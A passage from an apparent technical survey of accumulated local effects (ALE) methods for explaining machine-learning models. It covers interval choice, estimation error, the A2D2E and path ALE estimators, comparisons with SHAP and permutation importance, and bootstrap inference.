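Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the heterogeneity if GADGET can split on every feature that interacts with those of interest. This could produce many groups, each with its own plots, so they suggest stopping early when the goal is a simple explanation. But stopping early can miss some interactions. For example, the slope of x₁ might be 1 when x₂ and x₃ have the same sign and −1 when they don't. If the signs are independent and equally common, splitting on x₂ at 0 leaves both slopes equally common in each group, so the variance doesn't fall. A second split, on x₃, is needed to separate the slopes, but a rule that requires every split to reduce the variance would stop before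 making it.

The analyst can narrow the search by first identifying which features interact. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic (2008) measures the share of prediction variance that comes from one feature's interactions with all the others. In the RHALE example it is 0.998 for both x₂ and x₃ and 0 for x₁, so it detects the switch that derivatives miss. However, it is based on partial dependence and has the same extrapolation problem. Herbinger and colleagues add that nobody has established which values count as high.

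Their own test, PINT, judges whether a feature's heterogeneity is high by comparing it with what would arise by chance. It shuffles the outcomes among the observations, retrains the model and measures the heterogeneity again. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between the features and the outcome but keeps the correlations between features, so any remaining heterogeneity comes from noise and correlation. After many repetitions, PINT selects the features whose original heterogeneity is larger than almost all of the shuffled results. Each repetition requires training a new model, so the test takes far more computation than drawing the ALE curves.

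## How accurate is an ALE curve estimated from limited data?

An ALE curve is also harder to estimate when a feature's effect differs between observations, because the average in each interval depends on which observations happen to fall there. For DALE, the version of ALE that uses derivatives, Gkolemis and colleagues give the variance of an interval's average slope as the variance of the slopes in the interval divided by the number of observations in it. In the RHALE example, every slope of x₂ is 5 or −5, and the true average is zero. With 100 observations in an interval, the typical error of the average is 0.5. With five, it is 2.2, and the estimate can't be zero because an odd number of 5s and −5s can't cancel out.

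### Wide and narrow intervals

Wider intervals contain more observations, but the curve loses detail. An ALE curve is a straight line between two edges, so a peak inside a single interval disappears. Fritz shows this in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* with a model that predicts 10 when x₁ is between 4.9 and 5.1 and 0 otherwise. The data are 100 observations with x₁ spread evenly between 0 and 10. With 20 or 30 intervals, the ALE curve was flat because the nearest edges lay on either side of the peak, where the model predicts 0. With 50 intervals, the peak appeared, but only because the two observations near it happened to fall in different intervals.

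Narrow intervals make an ALE curve less accurate when the feature interacts with others. In an additive model, one observation per interval is enough. Fritz multiplied a cubic function of x₁ by x₂³ and again drew 100 observations. The curve was good with ten intervals. With 25, each interval had only four observations, and the curve was less accurate at high values of x₁, where x₂ was also high and the interaction was strongest. An error in one interval also raises or lowers every later point on the curve, because ALE adds up the intervals' effects from left to right.

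ALE estimates are especially sensitive to small changes in the data when the model has steps. In another of Fritz's examples, the estimated height of a step was −3, based on two observations. If x₂ had been slightly higher for one of them, the estimate would have been −1.

Apley and Zhu used 500 intervals for their single-feature plots of the census data, which put about 60 people in each. They set the interval edges at quantiles, so each interval holds a similar number of observations regardless of the curve's shape. A long straight stretch therefore gets as many intervals as a sharp bend with the same amount of data.

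### RHALE's automatic intervals

RHALE chooses both the number of intervals and their widths. It looks for the division that minimises

Σₖ τₖ σ̂ₖ² Δₖ, with τₖ = 1 − α nₖ/n,

where σ̂ₖ² is the measured variance of the slopes in interval k, Δₖ is the interval's width and nₖ is its number of observations. The measured variance is the true heterogeneity plus the blur from a changing average slope. Added up over the whole range, the true heterogeneity is the same for every division, so a smaller sum of variances means less blur. The factor τₖ gives a discount to intervals with many observations. Gkolemis and colleagues typically set α to 0.2 and require at least n/20 observations in each interval.

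The table shows the objective for two features whose observations are spread evenly. The first is x₂ in the RHALE example, and the second is the function x² between 0 and 1.

| Equal intervals | Slopes of 5 and −5 | x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 0.0008 |

RHALE would keep a single interval for x₂, because splitting it would remove no blur and would lose the discount. For x², it would use 20 intervals, the most allowed by the minimum number of points per interval.

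The algorithm finds the best division by placing a fine grid of possible edges along the feature and using dynamic programming, which builds the best division of the whole range from the best divisions of shorter stretches. With up to about 100 grid steps, this takes a couple of seconds however slow the model is, because the software computes the slopes only once.

Gkolemis and colleagues compared RHALE with equal-width intervals in 30 runs of 500 observations each. They used estimates from a million observations and 1,000 intervals as the true slopes. One test function had five straight pieces with slopes of 2, −2, 5, −10 and 0.5, and two of the pieces each covered only 5 per cent of the range. On this function, RHALE estimated both the average slopes and their heterogeneity more accurately than any number of equal intervals. It was nearly as accurate as the best equal division on a smooth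 function and on samples of 1,000 from the California housing data, though an analyst would not know in advance which equal division was best.

These tests favour RHALE somewhat. The narrowest pieces of the first function contained about 5 per cent of the observations, which is the usual minimum. The score for average slopes also compares each estimate with the true average over the same interval, so it doesn't directly penalise an interval that hides a bend.

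The usual minimum share of records per interval would be too high for the hour of the day in the bicycle data. Each hour has about 4.2 per cent of the records, so every interval would have to combine at least two hours, which would blur the commuting peaks. Gkolemis and colleagues say their defaults usually work well but may need adjusting, for example for very small datasets.

### Four sources of error

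Even perfectly chosen intervals can't correct a model that has learned the wrong function. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measure how far an estimated curve is from the curve of the true function that generated the data. They split the expected squared error at each point into

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

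| Part | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Model bias | Models trained on many different samples would still be wrong on average |
| Estimation bias | The estimated curve differs systematically from the model's exact curve |
| Model variance | A different training sample would produce a different model |
| Estimation variance | Different observations would produce a different curve for the same model |

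Partial dependence has no estimation bias if the curve is drawn from observations that were not used in training. ALE can have estimation bias even then, because its intervals have some width and may be empty.

For partial dependence, model bias is the model's average error across all the combinations of feature values that the method creates, including unrealistic ones. ALE is affected only by errors in the differences between predictions, so a model whose predictions are all too high by the same amount still gives the right curve.

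### Why ALE needs more observations

A partial dependence curve averages predictions over all n observations at every point, so its estimation variance is the variance of those predictions divided by n. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the ICE lines are parallel, and centring makes them identical. Any sample then gives the same centred curve, so the estimation variance of that curve is zero.

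Each step of an ALE curve uses only the observations in one interval. If σₖ² now stands for the variance of the differences in prediction across interval k, the main part of the estimation variance at a point is the sum of σₖ²/nₖ over the intervals up to that point. When all K intervals contain the same number of observations, nₖ is n/K and each term is σₖ²K/n. Here too, σₖ² is zero if the feature has no interactions.

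The switch x₃ in the RHALE example shows how much the factor K increases the estimation error. The height of the jump in the prediction at x₃ = 0 has a standard deviation of 5.8 across observations. The table gives the typical error in the estimated height with 1,000 observations.

| Method | Observations used for the jump | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| ALE with 10 intervals | 100 | 0.58 |
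| ALE with 100 intervals | 10 | 1.83 |

Using more intervals adds much less error when the effect is smooth, because the differences in prediction shrink along with the intervals. For x₂, the typical error in the curve's total rise from −1 to 1 is the same, 0.32, for ALE with 10 intervals, ALE with 100 intervals and partial dependence. Noise of the order of K/n is therefore mainly a problem for models with jumps, such as trees, and for intervals with very few observations. Heiß and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied ALE directly to a smooth function with an interaction. The error was closer to K/n in small samples and moved towards 1/n in large ones.

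An analyst can estimate this kind of noise by recomputing the curve on resampled data. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* applies this bootstrap approach to ALE.

### The simulations

Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three functions. Each dataset also contained two features with no effect on the outcome.

| Setting | True function | Features |
|---|---|---|
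| Simple | x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ | Normal; x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman | 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ | Independent |
| Feynman | A formula from physics for the interference of two waves | Independent |

They trained spline models and XGBoost models on 1,250 or 10,000 observations. A spline model adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features, while XGBoost is a form of gradient-boosted trees. They carefully tuned one version of each model and deliberately set another to overfit, meaning it fits the noise in its training data. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data and drew each curve at 100 points.

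They also compared three ways of using the data. The first used the same observations to train the model and draw the curve. The second used 80 per cent of the data to train the model and the remaining 20 per cent, the validation set, to draw the curve. The third was five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four-fifths of the data, draws each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves.

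The table shows the total variance of the curves for x₁ in the simple setting, for XGBoost with 1,250 observations.

| Data used for the curve | ALE, overfitted | ALE, tuned | Partial dependence, overfitted | Partial dependence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.011 |
| Validation set | 0.528 | 0.026 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| Cross-validation | 0.152 | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.009 |

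Moving to the validation set made the overfitted model's ALE curve five times as variable but hardly affected partial dependence. Estimation variance made up 0.492 of the 0.528. The validation set had 250 observations for about 100 intervals, an average of 2.5 per interval. About 8 per cent of the intervals would therefore be empty. With 10,000 observations, the mean squared error of the same curve was roughly an eighth as large.

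Cross-validation also has small folds, but every observation contributes to one of the five curves, and averaging the curves removes much of the noise. Averaging over five models also reduces model variance. Cross-validation therefore often gave the lowest variance, though not for the overfitted ALE curve of x₁.

Overfitting can create estimation variance where the true function would cause none. In the Friedman setting, x₄ has a linear effect and no interactions, but its ALE curves from the overfitted XGBoost models had an estimation variance of 0.70 on training data and 3.84 on the validation set, compared with 0.003 and 0.015 for partial dependence. XGBoost had probably learned interactions that don't exist. With tuned models, the ALE variances fell to 0.008 and 0.065.

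### Two methods, two true curves

The errors of ALE and partial dependence are not directly comparable, because Heiß and colleagues score each method against its own true curve. In the simple setting, the centred partial dependence curve of the true function for x₁ is the straight line x₁. The ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1), because x₂ tends to rise with x₁ and the two interact. At x₁ = 2, the correct value is therefore 2 for partial dependence and 3.35 for ALE.

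For the tuned XGBoost models trained on 1,250 observations, the mean squared error for x₁ on training data was 0.281 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. The partial dependence curve was far from its target, and almost all of that error was bias. Because the two methods estimate different targets, these figures don't mean that ALE is 17 times as accurate at the same task.

The most plausible cause is extrapolation, because trees can't extend the product x₁x₂ into regions without data. The tuned spline models have smooth surfaces that can extend it there, and their partial dependence error was only 0.005.

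### Training data or held-out data?

Some practitioners estimate effect curves from training data because there are more of them, while others use held-out data because the model may have overfitted. Heiß and colleagues conclude that held-out data are preferable in theory, but that training data are safe in practice and often better. In their simulations, any bias from reusing the training data was negligible, even for overfitted models, and the larger sample mattered more. For ALE with 1,250 observations, the bias was often lower on training data, probably because fewer intervals were empty. Heiß and colleagues recommend cross-validation when a model may be overfitted.

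This advice does not apply to permutation importance, because an overfitted model has an artificially low error on its training data, which can distort the importance score. An effect curve doesn't use the outcomes, so an analyst could draw an ALE curve from both training and held-out observations, or add observations whose outcomes are unknown.

Cross-validation produces an ALE curve averaged over five models, which is useful for studying the process behind the data. An auditor who has to explain one particular model needs that model's own curve, even if the model is overfitted.

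The evidence comes from two kinds of model and datasets with at most seven features, and only one setting had correlated features. Heiß and colleagues have no theory yet for curves drawn from training data or by cross-validation, and they didn't study cases where the training data differ from the data used for the curve. They also computed the true ALE curves with the same intervals as the estimated ones, so the measured errors don't include detail lost to wide intervals. Some of the variance estimates were unstable, and for a few ALE curves the estimation variance came out larger than the total variance.

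### More predictions around each observation

Another way to reduce noise is to estimate each observation's slope from more predictions. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, propose an estimator called A2D2E, which uses the same intervals as ALE and also adds up the average slopes. ALE compares two predictions per observation, while A2D2E places a small cube around the observation and gets a prediction at every corner. The slope is the average prediction on the cube's right side minus the average on its left side, divided by the length of an edge.

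For f = x₁x₂, a square with edges of length 1 centered on the observation (2.2, 2) has corners at x₁ = 1.7 and 2.7 and at x₂ = 1.5 and 2.5. The predictions average 5.4 at the right corners and 3.4 at the left corners, so the estimated slope in x₁ is 2, which is correct.

The corners of the cube are a D-optimal design. Among designs within the cube, they give the most precise estimate of a linear model's coefficients if the deviations from linearity behave like independent random noise. A trained model's deviations are not random, so the design is only approximately optimal. Chang and Chang prove that their curve converges to the ALE curve of the true function as the sample grows and the intervals and cubes shrink, if the trained model converges to that function fast enough.

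The tests of A2D2E used six additive functions, for which ALE and partial dependence have the same true curve, so their errors can be compared. The model was k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training observations. The table shows the root mean squared error, averaged over the features, for the function x₁ + x₂² with an unused third feature. When the features were dependent, the second and third each equalled x₁ plus noise.

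| Features | Partial dependence | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.031 | 0.109 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.083 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.091 |

A2D2E was more accurate than ALE in all 18 combinations of function and dependence. Partial dependence was the most accurate method in nine of them, including all six with independent features. The comparison with DALE means little, because a flat line would score 0.196 here. DALE uses derivatives, which miss the jumps that make up most of the change in nearest-neighbour predictions.

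In the hardest case, where x₁ dominated the function and the dependence was strongest, no estimator did much better than a flat line. The flat line's error would have been about 1.57, compared with 1.60 for ALE and 1.52 for A2D2E. The problem lay in the nearest-neighbour model, which can hardly separate the features' effects when their values are nearly equal.

A second test used 1,000 observations and the true function instead of a trained model. The function changes abruptly just outside the data, much like the one in the DALE paper.

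| Number of intervals | ALE | DALE | A2D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.97 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| 5 | 10.03 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

A2D2E and DALE gave practically identical results, so for a differentiable model, using the cube offers almost no improvement over using the derivative. The cube is mainly useful for models without derivatives. The best number of intervals also depends heavily on the data. Here, the values of x₁ cluster around five centres, which suits five intervals. With 40 intervals, the steps across the gaps between clusters are estimated from few observations.

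Chang and Chang acknowledge that their method improves only modestly on ALE when the model isn't sensitive to inputs outside its training data. The two methods had almost the same errors with neural networks and three functions that included interactions.

The cube also takes much more computation as features are added, because p features give it 2ᵖ corners. A2D2E uses the same corners for every feature's curve, so with three features it took about as long as ALE to draw all the curves. With eight features, it took nearly three times as long. With 20, it would need more than a million predictions per observation, while ALE would need 40.

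## Can an importance score be computed from ALE?

Once an analyst has an ALE curve for every feature, the simplest way to rank the features is by how much each curve varies over the data. Zhu and Apley define a feature's main-effect importance as the variance of its centred curve,

Var[f_ALE(X_j)].

The analyst estimates it by squaring the centred height at each observation's interval and averaging the squares. In the six-observation example for f = x₁x₂, the heights were −2, −0.5 and 2.5, with two observations at each, so the score is (4 + 0.25 + 6.25)/3 = 3.5. A flat curve scores zero. Computing the score from an existing curve requires no further predictions.

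In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) had already scored features by how flat their partial dependence curves were. For a numerical feature, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights at a grid of values. For a categorical feature, it is the range of the heights divided by four. They tested the score on a neural network trained on the Friedman function from the previous section, with five useless features added. It ranked the five features in the function highest, while two older methods based on the network's weights each ranked a useless feature above a real one.

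Alibi's *Partial Dependence Variance* documents a software implementation of this score. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* also builds its scores from partial dependence curves, but it estimates the curves without a trained model, so the scores describe the data rather than how a particular model uses it.

Greenwell and colleagues weight every grid value equally, whereas the ALE variance weights every observation equally. The rare diagnosis from the first section adds 5 to the prediction. Under their rule for categories, it scores 5/4 = 1.25 however few patients have it. The standard deviation of its ALE curve is 0.70 when 2 per cent of patients have the diagnosis, and would fall to 0.16 if only one in a thousand did.

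### Adding the interactions

Both scores can be zero for a feature whose effects cancel, such as x₂ in the example with slopes of 5 and −5. *Variable Importance Plots*, koalaverse's guide to software based on Greenwell and colleagues' work, suggests scoring each ICE line and averaging the scores. Every line for x₂ is straight and has a standard deviation of 2.9, so the feature also scores 2.9. But ICE lines cover the feature's whole range, so this method again relies on extrapolation.

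Greenwell and colleagues also propose a score for the interaction between two features, which measures how much each feature's importance changes with the other's value. In a boosted tree model of the Friedman function, the score identified the only true interaction, while the H-statistic ranked two pairs of useless features highest. However, the score does not always reflect a change in the direction of a feature's effect. In the example, x₂ has an importance of 2.9 whether its slope is 5 or −5, so only the change in the importance of x₃ reveals the interaction.

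With ALE, the analyst can add a feature's two-feature surfaces to its curve and take the variance of the sum. Zhu and Apley provide a convenient example,

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5),

where the features are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope in x₁ is 2x₂, which averages 1, so the ALE curve is x₁ − 0.5 and its variance is 1/12, or 0.083. The surface is 2(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), with a variance of 4 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 0.028. The variance of their sum is 0.111.

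This approach omits interactions among three or more features. Zhu and Apley suggest checking what share of the variance in the predictions the curves and two-feature surfaces all reproduce together. If the share is close to 1, the omitted interactions hardly matter. The analyst also needs a surface for every pair of features, or 19,900 surfaces for 200 features.

### Many paths instead of one curve

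Path ALE, the main proposal in Zhu and Apley's December 2025 paper, includes interactions of every order without drawing surfaces. It keeps the local effects within each interval separate instead of averaging them, then joins one from each interval into a path, which produces many curves. The table shows the paths for the six observations of f = x₁x₂, with their heights at the right edge of each interval.

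| Interval of x₁ | Local effects | Lower path | Upper path | ALE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The ALE curve is the average of the two paths. Zhu and Apley next shift each path vertically so that all the paths are zero at one shared point, which they choose to make the final score as small as possible. Here that point is x₁ = 2, so the heights become −1, 0 and 2 for the lower path and −2, 0 and 4 for the upper one. The total importance of x₁ is the variance of these six heights, 3.92.

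The total is the variance of the average path, which is the main-effect importance of 3.5, plus the average spread of the paths around that average, 0.42. The spread can't be negative, and it is zero only when all the paths coincide. Zhu and Apley use this to prove that total importance is at least as large as main-effect importance, and that the two are equal only when the model is additive in the feature.

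In the example with a main-effect importance of 0.083, the slopes at any x₁ are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The paths are therefore straight lines, 2u(x₁ − 0.5), where u runs from 0 for the lowest slope to 1 for the highest. Their variance is the average of 4u² (4/3) times the variance of x₁ (1/12), so the total importance is 0.111, the same as with the surface.

| Score for x₁ | Value |
|---|---|
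| Variance of the ALE curve | 0.083 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.090 |
| Path ALE | 0.111 |
| Half the permutation importance | 0.111 |

SHAP gives a lower score than path ALE because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to x₂. In the example with slopes of 5 and −5, the ALE curve is flat, but path ALE gives x₂ a score of 8.3, again half its permutation importance.

### Which local effects belong together?

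There are only a few ways to form the paths with two observations per interval but a great many with 60, and the choice affects the score. Zhu and Apley propose two rules for choosing.

Quantile paths join local effects of the same rank. One path takes the smallest effect in every interval, the next takes the second smallest, and so on. This is quick to compute, but it exaggerates the importance of features in models with jagged predictions, such as random forests. Suppose a model is additive apart from random noise in its predictions. A path made of unusually low effects from 50 intervals adds up 50 errors in the same direction, so the total is about 50 times the size of a typical error. If the path joined effects regardless of their size, the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be only about seven times the size of one error (the square root of 50).

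Quantile paths can also exaggerate importance when there is no noise. In the model f = x₂|x₁|, let x₁ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let x₂ be −1 or 1 with equal probability. When x₂ is 1, the prediction falls until x₁ reaches 0 and then rises. But the largest slope is 1 at every value of x₁, so the top quantile path rises over the whole range, even though no observation's prediction does. Quantile paths give x₁ a score of 1/3. Paths that keep x₂ constant give 1/12, which is half the permutation importance.

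Connected paths join observations that have similar values on the other features. With only one other feature, the analyst can sort the observations by it. With several, Zhu and Apley use a procedure similar to growing a decision tree.

1. Start with all the observations in each interval.
2. Choose one of the other features and split every interval's observations at their own median for that feature. The best choice is the feature that produces the largest differences in average local effect between the two halves, added up over the intervals.
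3. Split the resulting groups in the same way until each contains one observation per interval.
4. Join the observations in each group into a path.

The procedure prioritises features that interact strongly with the feature of interest, so neighbouring steps on a path tend to have similar values for those features. Zhu and Apley call the resulting score connected path ALE.

### The score still depends on correlation

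In an additive model, the path ALE score doesn't depend on how the features are correlated, which is one of its main advantages over conditional permutation. When features interact, the score can depend on their correlation. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the main-effect importance of x₁ is ρ²/2 and its total importance is 1 − ρ²/2.

| ρ | Main effect | Total | Difference |
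|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.19 |

The function is the same in every row, but as the correlation grows, the total falls and the interaction seems to disappear. This happens because observations with the same x₁ have increasingly similar values of x₂, so their local effects differ less. The difference between the two scores is 1 − ρ², the same factor by which conditional permutation reduces the importance of a correlated feature in a linear model. Zhu and Apley consider that reduction a serious fault, but it also affects the interaction part of their own score. They acknowledge that this part measures interaction strength imperfectly, but the reason they give is that it depends on the choice of paths.

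### One hundred neural networks

Zhu and Apley first compared the scores in a simulation similar to their earlier one, which used neural networks and the running example, f = x₁ + x₂². This time they trained 100 networks, each on 200 new observations. The table gives the square roots of the scores, which have the same units as the predictions. Standard deviations across the runs are in brackets.

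| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Run with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ALE curve | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Connected path ALE | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| SHAP | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |
| Permutation importance | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |

The true function gives 0.293 for x₁ and 0.304 for x₂, or 0.414 and 0.429 on the permutation-importance scale. All the methods ranked the features correctly on average, but an analyst normally has only one model. The SHAP score for x₂ varied about four times as much between runs as the ALE scores did. In one run, SHAP assigned nearly all the importance to x₁.

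The networks again predicted well near the data, so the variation probably comes from extrapolation. The conditions favour ALE, as they did in the earlier simulation. Zhu and Apley report that in their next test, which used much larger samples, the permutation and SHAP scores varied about as little as the ALE scores.

### Three models with the same accuracy

The next test used 10,000 observations of four features, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₂ and x₃. x₁, x₂ and x₃ each contributed one term to the outcome, x₁ and x₂ also interacted, and x₄ had no effect. Zhu and Apley scaled all four terms, including the interaction, to have a variance of 4/3. The correct total importances, again as square roots of variances, are therefore 1.63 for both x₁ and x₂ and 1.15 for x₃.

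They trained a neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest, all with an R² of about 0.97.

| Model | Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Connected path ALE | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | Connected path ALE | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Random forest | Connected path ALE | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| Neural network | Permutation | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | Permutation | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
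| Random forest | Permutation | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| Boosted trees | SHAP | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

Connected path ALE ranked x₁ and x₂ close together and well above x₃ for every model. Permutation importance did so only for the neural network, and for the forest it ranked x₃ above x₂. SHAP ranked x₃ above x₂ for both tree models, and first for the forest. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on data with independent features, the tree models, especially the forest, were much less accurate than the neural network. This supports extrapolation as the cause of the different rankings.

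The quantile paths performed worse than the connected ones on the forest. They gave x₃ a score of 1.77 and the useless x₄ a score of 0.21, compared with 1.24 and 0.04 for connected paths.

Ranking the features correctly was harder for SHAP than for path ALE in this test. SHAP credits each feature with only half of the interaction, so its correct scores are close, at 1.29 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.15 for x₃. An error large enough to reverse this gap would leave the path ALE ranking unchanged. A small gap does not explain permutation importance's poor result, because its correct scores are further apart, at 2.31 and 1.63.

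Zhu and Apley say that an importance score should describe the trained model, but they judge the scores by the function that generated the data. If a forest responds strongly to x₃ at combinations of feature values absent from the data, a high permutation score for x₃ may describe the forest correctly. Their choice makes sense for an analyst who cares only about realistic inputs, where the three models make almost the same predictions, but less sense for an auditor who wants to know how the model would respond to unusual inputs.

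### Working days and rush hour

Zhu and Apley's last example uses the bicycle data, with ten features and 17,333 hours. A neural network predicted the logarithm of hourly rentals, and its R² was around 0.93 when its predictions were converted back to rentals. The table shows the square roots of the scores for five features.

| Feature | ALE main effect | Connected path ALE | Permutation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
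| Hour | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.27 |
| Working day | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| "Feeling" temperature | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Quarter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Holiday | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The working-day feature has a main effect of only 0.09, so an analyst who looked only at ALE curves would probably dismiss it. Yet its total importance is 0.56, second only to that of the hour. In terms of variance, the main effect accounts for less than 3 per cent of the total. Zhu and Apley computed the two-feature surfaces and found that the strongest interaction was with the hour. The morning and evening peaks are pronounced on working days and disappear on other days. Comparing the main and total scores thus shows which features need a two-feature plot, but not which other feature to include in it.

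Permutation importance also ranks working day second. SHAP ranks it fourth, behind quarter and temperature, partly because SHAP gives half of the interaction to the hour.

The scores for the hour are harder to explain. Permutation scores in this table are √2 times as large as path ALE scores when a model is additive. Dividing the hour's permutation score by √2 gives 1.32, well below its path ALE score of 1.98. Zhu and Apley don't discuss the difference. Some of it may come from shifting all the paths to zero at one shared point. In their formulas, the path ALE score equals the average variance of the individual paths plus an amount that depends on this point. Daily patterns differ so much between working days and weekends that perhaps no single hour keeps this amount small.

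### Computing time

Path ALE uses the same 2n predictions per feature as an ordinary ALE curve. Zhu and Apley timed the methods on a laptop for the four-feature simulation and the bicycle data.

| Score | Time per feature |
|---|---|
| ALE variance or quantile path ALE | Less than 1 second |
| Connected path ALE | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Permutation importance, 50 shuffles | 10 seconds to 1 minute |
| SHAP | 12 to 40 minutes |

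ALE's speed advantage over permutation importance depends on the number of shuffles. Five shuffles, the software's default, should take about one to six seconds, similar to connected path ALE. The SHAP times are for explaining all 17,333 hourly training observations with 200 predictions each per feature, or about 3.5 million predictions per feature, compared with about 35,000 for path ALE. Explaining a random tenth of the observations would reduce the SHAP time to between one and four minutes but add some sampling error.

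### Should importance scores add up?

Zhu and Apley begin their paper by listing the properties they want an importance score to have. It should be fast to compute, avoid extrapolation, and give unused features a score of zero. It should come in main-effect and total versions that the analyst can compare. For an additive model, it should depend only on the feature's own component f_j. It should not require additional prediction models or a model of the features' distribution.

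Zhu and Apley both invented path ALE and chose these properties, so it is unsurprising that the method has all of them. They acknowledge that some of the properties are debatable. None of the properties concerns whether a feature makes the model more accurate, so path ALE would give a high score to x in the first section's model f = x, even though the outcome is pure noise. Zhu and Apley also left conditional scores out of their numerical tests because they had already judged them unsuitable on theoretical grounds.

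They deliberately did not require the scores of all the features to add up to the variance of the predictions, although this is a popular property. Their argument uses the linear model f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal features. At a correlation of −0.9, the two features nearly cancel, and the predictions have a variance of only 0.2. If the scores had to add up to that variance, each feature would get 0.1, although raising either one by 1 raises the prediction by 1. At a correlation of 0.9, each would get 1.9. Path ALE gives each feature a score of 1 in both cases.

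Zhu and Apley consider the low scores especially misleading if somebody could later break the correlation by controlling the two features separately. A factory might do this with two machine settings that operators had always adjusted together. But the score of 1 would then be useful only if the model also predicted correctly at the new combinations of settings. ALE avoids such combinations, so it can't show whether the model's predictions there are correct.

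The case for requiring importance scores to add up to the variance of the predictions is stronger when the question is about the predictions people actually received. Suppose a lender asks why its applicants' credit scores differ. At a correlation of −0.9, the credit scores hardly differ. The path ALE scores add up to 2, which is ten times the variance of the credit scores, so the lender couldn't present them as shares of the differences.

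Path ALE scores can add up to more than the variance of the predictions, even when the features are independent. In the example where each feature has a main effect of 0.083 and a total score of 0.111, the total scores add up to 0.222 but the variance is 0.194, because each score includes the whole interaction. Splitting the interaction equally would give each feature 0.097, and the scores would then add up to the variance, but x₁'s score would no longer measure how much the prediction varies when only x₁ changes. Zhu and Apley accept that the better choice may depend on the application.

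### Effect sizes in the units of the outcome

Chitu Okoli's *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* instead summarises the ordinary ALE curve with measures that resemble the effect sizes of classical statistics. ALE deviation is the average absolute height of the centred curve, weighted by the number of observations in each interval. ALE range gives the curve's lowest and highest values. For the rare diagnosis from the first section, the deviation is 0.20 and the range runs from −0.1 to 4.9. Both measures are needed to show that the effect is small on average but large for a few patients.

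Each measure also has a normalised version in percentile points of the outcome, so analysts can compare effects across datasets with different units. An effect that would move a typical observation from the median to the 60th percentile counts as 10 points.

Okoli's main example uses data from 160 schools, whose average mathematics scores have a median of 12.9. The model is a sum of smooth curves and category effects, so it contains no interactions. Okoli added a column of random numbers as a check.

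| Feature | Deviation | Range | Deviation in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 1.06 | −6.80 to 2.60 | 12.7 |
| Public or Catholic school | 0.38 | −0.34 to 0.42 | 5.0 |
| Random numbers | 0.36 | −1.37 to 1.55 | 4.8 |

The random numbers have almost the same average effect as the type of school, and their effects span a wider range. A flexible model fits some pattern to any column, so the analyst needs a way to tell a real effect from noise.

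### Bootstrap intervals and significance tests

Okoli uses the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Each sample would normally produce its own ALE intervals, so the curves could not be averaged point by point. Okoli therefore keeps the interval edges from the full dataset.

For a large dataset and a model already tested on held-out data, redrawing the ALE curve for each bootstrap sample is enough. For a small dataset, Okoli recommends also retraining the model on each sample, and suggests that most datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows are probably small. With the school data, retraining made the confidence intervals much wider, so bootstrapping without retraining had greatly overstated the reliability of the curves.

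The significance tests compare each feature with random ones. Okoli's R package ale retrains the model with a random feature, 1,000 times by default, and records the size of that feature's effect each time. The results define a band around the median outcome that contains the whole ALE curve for 95 per cent of random features. Okoli treats a part of a real feature's curve as meaningful only if its bootstrap interval lies entirely outside the band.

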